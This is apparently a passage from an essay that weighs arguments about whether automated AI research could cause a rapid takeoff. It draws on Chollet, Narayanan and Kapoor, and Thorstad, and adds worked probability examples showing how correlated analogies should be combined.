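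This answers the argument from the theorem. The octopus is also a weak example, since people have learned to fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon without having evolved to do either. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection didn't favour brains that could develop without culture, because children always grew up around other people. His counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level in three days without studying human games. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which much of AI research lacks.

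Chollet's point about bottlenecks is stronger. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and that any problem-solving process can be sped up. But he expects no explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This agrees with Thorstad's objection and allows for a period of faster progress.

Chollet also reasons by analogy. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he argues that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially, and concludes that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate. Measuring scientific progress requires comparing the importance of very different discoveries. Software efficiency is easier to measure, and it has grown exponentially along with the number of people working on it. So AI research hasn't followed the pattern that Chollet finds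 in science as a whole.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners changed the layout and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. A new method has to become a useful product, and then people and institutions have to change how they work. They also argue that power over the environment matters, not intelligence as such, and that humans have always increased their power by using better tools, which will include AI.

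The comparison with electricity identifies a cause of delay that is clearly present in hospitals, courts and most businesses, which is a strong reason to doubt that the whole economy will change within a few years of a breakthrough. It applies less inside an AI company, where the people who build a new research tool can start using it the same day. Patel could therefore be right about AI progress while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, at least for some years. The comparison doesn't show how far AI progress could get ahead of economic change.

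### Two ways of not starting from scratch

Supporters often answer the charge of speculation by saying that the argument doesn't start from scratch. They may mean this as a claim about the evidence or about AI itself.

There is enough evidence that a rapid takeoff shouldn't be given a tiny prior probability. Growth economics describes a mechanism for acceleration and a condition under which it occurs, the long-run growth record contains at least one large acceleration, and researchers have measured rapid progress in algorithms. The commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* uses Roodman's fitted curve to argue that continued acceleration would be ordinary because it would extend a very old pattern.

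That goes too far, because the data on ancient growth are too poor to establish the pattern and the world economy has fallen below it since 1960. The evidence does make a prior of one in a million unreasonable, but it doesn't determine whether the prior should be 3% or 30%, or whether the loop in AI is strong enough to accelerate. Anyone who used the growth record to choose a prior can't use it again to raise the result.

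Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the abstract of his working paper, but "undersupported" in the published version. The first charge means that there is good reason to think the assumptions false, and the second that there is too little reason to think them true. The evidence from economics and algorithms is a fair answer to the first charge but only a partial answer to the second, because some estimates of returns are above one and others are below it.

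Applied to AI, the reply means that an automated researcher would inherit most of what it needs, including a large part of written human knowledge, data centres full of chips and a working process for training and testing models. Chollet's view of intelligence may support this reply more than he intends. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes him as saying that human intelligence is largely stored outside the brain, in civilisation. Language models learn from much of that store.

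This inheritance explains how AI research could speed up soon after AI becomes good enough at it, since AI would not first have to rediscover physics or build its own chip industry. But a head start does not imply acceleration, because an AI system could start with everything people know and still improve at a steady pace.

AI that took over research from humans would also inherit their difficulties. Human researchers have already found many of the easy ideas, so the ones left for AI would tend to be harder. The process it would take over includes training runs that last for months and experiments that have to share a limited supply of chips. AI might shorten these delays, but taking over the process doesn't show that it would.

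### Who has to prove what?

The burden of proof depends on the claim. The claim that superintelligence will arrive within two years of automated research needs much more evidence than the claim that it might. But the prediction that progress will continue at about the old pace needs evidence too. If AI supplied a thousand times as much research labour, progress would stay near that pace only if something stopped nearly all of the labour from being useful. Sceptics should say what that would be, and some do, citing limits on experiments or computing power.

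How much the charge matters also depends on what the claim is used for. A 10% chance of a rapid takeoff is too low to justify believing that one will happen, but it can be enough to justify preparing for one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if a rapid takeoff happened. At 10%, it would prevent $5 billion of damage on average, so it is worthwhile. At 1%, it would prevent only $500 million on average, which is less than it costs.

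This reasoning is open to abuse when the stakes are enormous. In the interview with Haimes, Thorstad describes a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Under many theories of rational choice, a large enough prize outweighs any certain benefit, even if the chance of winning is one in a quadrillion. Thorstad isn't sure how to avoid this and says the alternatives have problems too. The case for preparing is much safer if the probability comes from evidence and is not tiny, which is another reason to be careful when combining the arguments.

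### Adding up analogies without counting twice

Suppose someone gives a rapid takeoff a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. They judge that brain simulation, the gap between apes and humans, and past jumps in growth are analogies that each provide evidence twice as likely if a rapid takeoff is coming as if it isn't. If the three analogies are independent, the odds double three times, to 8 to 9, and the probability rises to about 47%.

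The three arguments are not independent, because they all assume that AI research will keep producing improvements faster than further improvements get harder to find. If that assumption is false, all three fail. Simulated researchers cause an explosion only if their extra research keeps producing improvements. A small change to an ape's brain is a guide to AI only if AI's later gains also stay within reach. The growth record is relevant only if the loop between ideas and researchers works for software too.

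If the three add nothing to one another, they count as one. The odds double once, to 2 to 9, and the probability is about 18%. The difference is large at any reasonable prior:

| Prior probability | Three arguments that share one assumption | Three independent arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 30% | 46% | 77% |

The right answer may lie in between, because each analogy can add some separate information. If the first analogy doubles the odds and the second and third each multiply them by 1.3, a prior of 10% rises to about 27%. Sceptics have to make the same adjustment, because drugs, crops and computer chips are three examples of a single objection, that ideas are getting harder to find.

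AI's results in mathematics mostly support a different step in the argument, that AI will be able to do the research at all. Suppose someone gives AI a 40% chance of being able to do it, and gives the loop a 25% chance of accelerating if it can. The chance of both is 10%. If the mathematics raises the first figure to 90%, the chance of both rises to about 23%. Even if the first figure were 100%, the chance of both could not go above 25% without better evidence about the loop.

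A direct measurement of the feedback loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI, would be more useful than another analogy. If AI companies showed that software progress slows whenever they hold computing power fixed, however much research AI does, the arguments from brains, apes and economic history would all become much weaker.
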